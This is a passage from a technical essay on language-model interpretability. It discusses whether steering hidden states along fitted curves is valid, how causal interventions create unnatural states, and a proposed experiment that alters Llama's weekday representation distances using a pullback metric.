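$$\exp\left(-\frac{(x-300)^2+(x-700)^2}{4\cdot100^2}\right)\;\propto\;\exp\left(-\frac{(x-500)^2}{2\cdot100^2}\right),$$

which is a normal distribution with a mean of 500 and the same standard deviation of 100. The final rescaling would tend to make it narrower.

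The extra spread probably comes from the tails of the model's outputs. In a normal distribution with a mean of 700, the number 300 is about 0.0003 times as likely as 700, and 300 is then about 14 per cent as likely as 500 at the halfway state. If the model instead made 300 about 0.007 times as likely as 700, 300 would be 61 per cent as likely as 500 there. Small errors in the tails could therefore make the steered output much broader, even though they hardly affect ordinary predictions.

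Sarfati and colleagues also found that the model's outputs can become broad without any steering. When they switched the source of the numbers from a mean of 300 to a mean of 700, the mean of the model's predictions adjusted quickly, but the predictions spread out and took about 300 tokens to narrow again. A broad output halfway between the two means may therefore be natural when the model is uncertain which distribution the numbers come from. It would be classed as unnatural if naturalness were measured by distance from a curve fitted to settled predictions.

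Another method used linear probes, each trained to recognise one mean from the hidden state. Moving along a single direction between two probes again changed the spread. Following the probes as they vary with the mean kept the spread about right, but only for means between about 300 and 500.

### Unnatural states and flexible mappings

An intervention can create a hidden state that no prompt would produce. Grant, Han and colleagues tested three common methods in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025). One shifts a state by the average difference between two groups, another reconstructs it from a small set of learned features, and the third learns which directions to exchange between two states. They compared the altered states with natural ones using earth mover's distance, which measures how far the points in one set have to move to match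 another. With all three methods, the altered states were farther from natural states than two sets of natural states were from each other. An intervention can produce such states even when it has the intended effect on the model's answers.

In the toy model with the large copy, replacing spring's copy with autumn's gives the hidden state $(1,0,-5,0)$, which never occurs in an ordinary run. Suppose a later layer also computes the difference between the third entry and five times the first. In ordinary runs this difference is zero for every season, so it never affects the answer. After the exchange its size is 10, which could change the output a great deal. If it did, we would wrongly conclude that the copy matters for ordinary prompts.

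Wurgaft and colleagues reply briefly that they fit their curves to natural hidden states. This should make curved steering more realistic than straight steering, but it doesn't make every inserted state natural. No weekday prompt has an answer between Monday and Tuesday, so the model has no natural centroids there. Curved steering also combines 64 components from the curve with the rest of a hidden state from a different prompt. Measuring how far these combined states lie from natural ones would show how serious the problem is.

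Odd outputs from steering a hidden state along a straight line also have more than one possible explanation. The model may use the curve to represent the answers, or it may respond unpredictably to hidden states it doesn't normally produce.

Another objection is that, with a flexible enough mapping, researchers can describe a network's hidden states so that almost any proposed variable appears to control the output. Wurgaft and colleagues cite Sutter, Minder and colleagues' *The non-linear representation dilemma* (2025) for the point that arbitrarily complex descriptions allow such degenerate solutions.

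Even a simple curve leaves some of this freedom. In the original toy model, suppose we join the hidden states, and likewise the outputs, in the same wrong order (spring, autumn, summer, winter). Steering along straight lines between the hidden states keeps the outputs within 0.022 of the output curve, so the test would seem to confirm the wrong order.

Wurgaft and colleagues argue that fitting the curve to natural hidden states helps rule out degenerate solutions. With this method, researchers can't place the centroids wherever they like, but they can still supply the order of the centroids, as Wurgaft and colleagues did for letters and ages.

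Holding out an answer would also make the steering test stricter. Suppose we fit a circle through the toy model's hidden states for spring, summer and winter, leaving out autumn. Halfway along the arc from summer to winter that skips spring, the circle reaches $(-1,0)$, where the model gives autumn a probability of 0.776. At the midpoint of a straight line between summer and winter, that probability is only 0.25. In the model with a separate entry for each season, a circle through the other three states would never make autumn the most likely answer. Success would therefore be evidence that the curvature has meaning, and Llama's 91 ages would provide many answers to hold out.

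### Changing the distances but not the part that later layers read

A more direct experiment would change the distances between hidden states without changing the later layers or the part of each state that those layers use. In the toy model with the large copy, deleting the fourth entry would leave every output unchanged but lower the correlation between hidden-state distances and output distances from 1 to 0.18. Stretching one entry had a similar effect in the earlier example.

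For Llama, researchers could use the pullback metric at layer 28 to split the differences between weekday centroids into a part that strongly affects the output and a part that hardly affects it. They would keep the first part and change the second, for example so that Monday's hidden state is closer to Thursday's than to Tuesday's. They would then insert the altered states into the prompts and recompute the distances between the outputs.

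The changes to the hidden states should be no larger than the natural variation between prompts, to avoid the problem that Grant and colleagues describe. Random changes of the same size would provide a comparison. Researchers would also need to check each altered state by running the model, because the pullback metric is accurate only for small changes.

If changing the hidden-state distances left the outputs the same, those distances would not cause the output distances. The original correlation would arise because the answer shapes both the part of the hidden state that later layers use and the part they don't. Steering could still work, but the distances between centroids would poorly predict how much a steering step changes the output.

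If the outputs for Monday and Thursday instead became more alike in proportion to the new distances, this would be strong evidence for the causal claim. It would also mean the pullback metric does not capture an effect that appears only with larger changes. If unrelated tokens became more likely, the altered states were probably too unnatural to show how the model normally works.

The second part might also be too small to change the distances noticeably. If so, nearly all of the distance between weekday centroids would lie in directions that later layers use, which would support the causal claim without further intervention.
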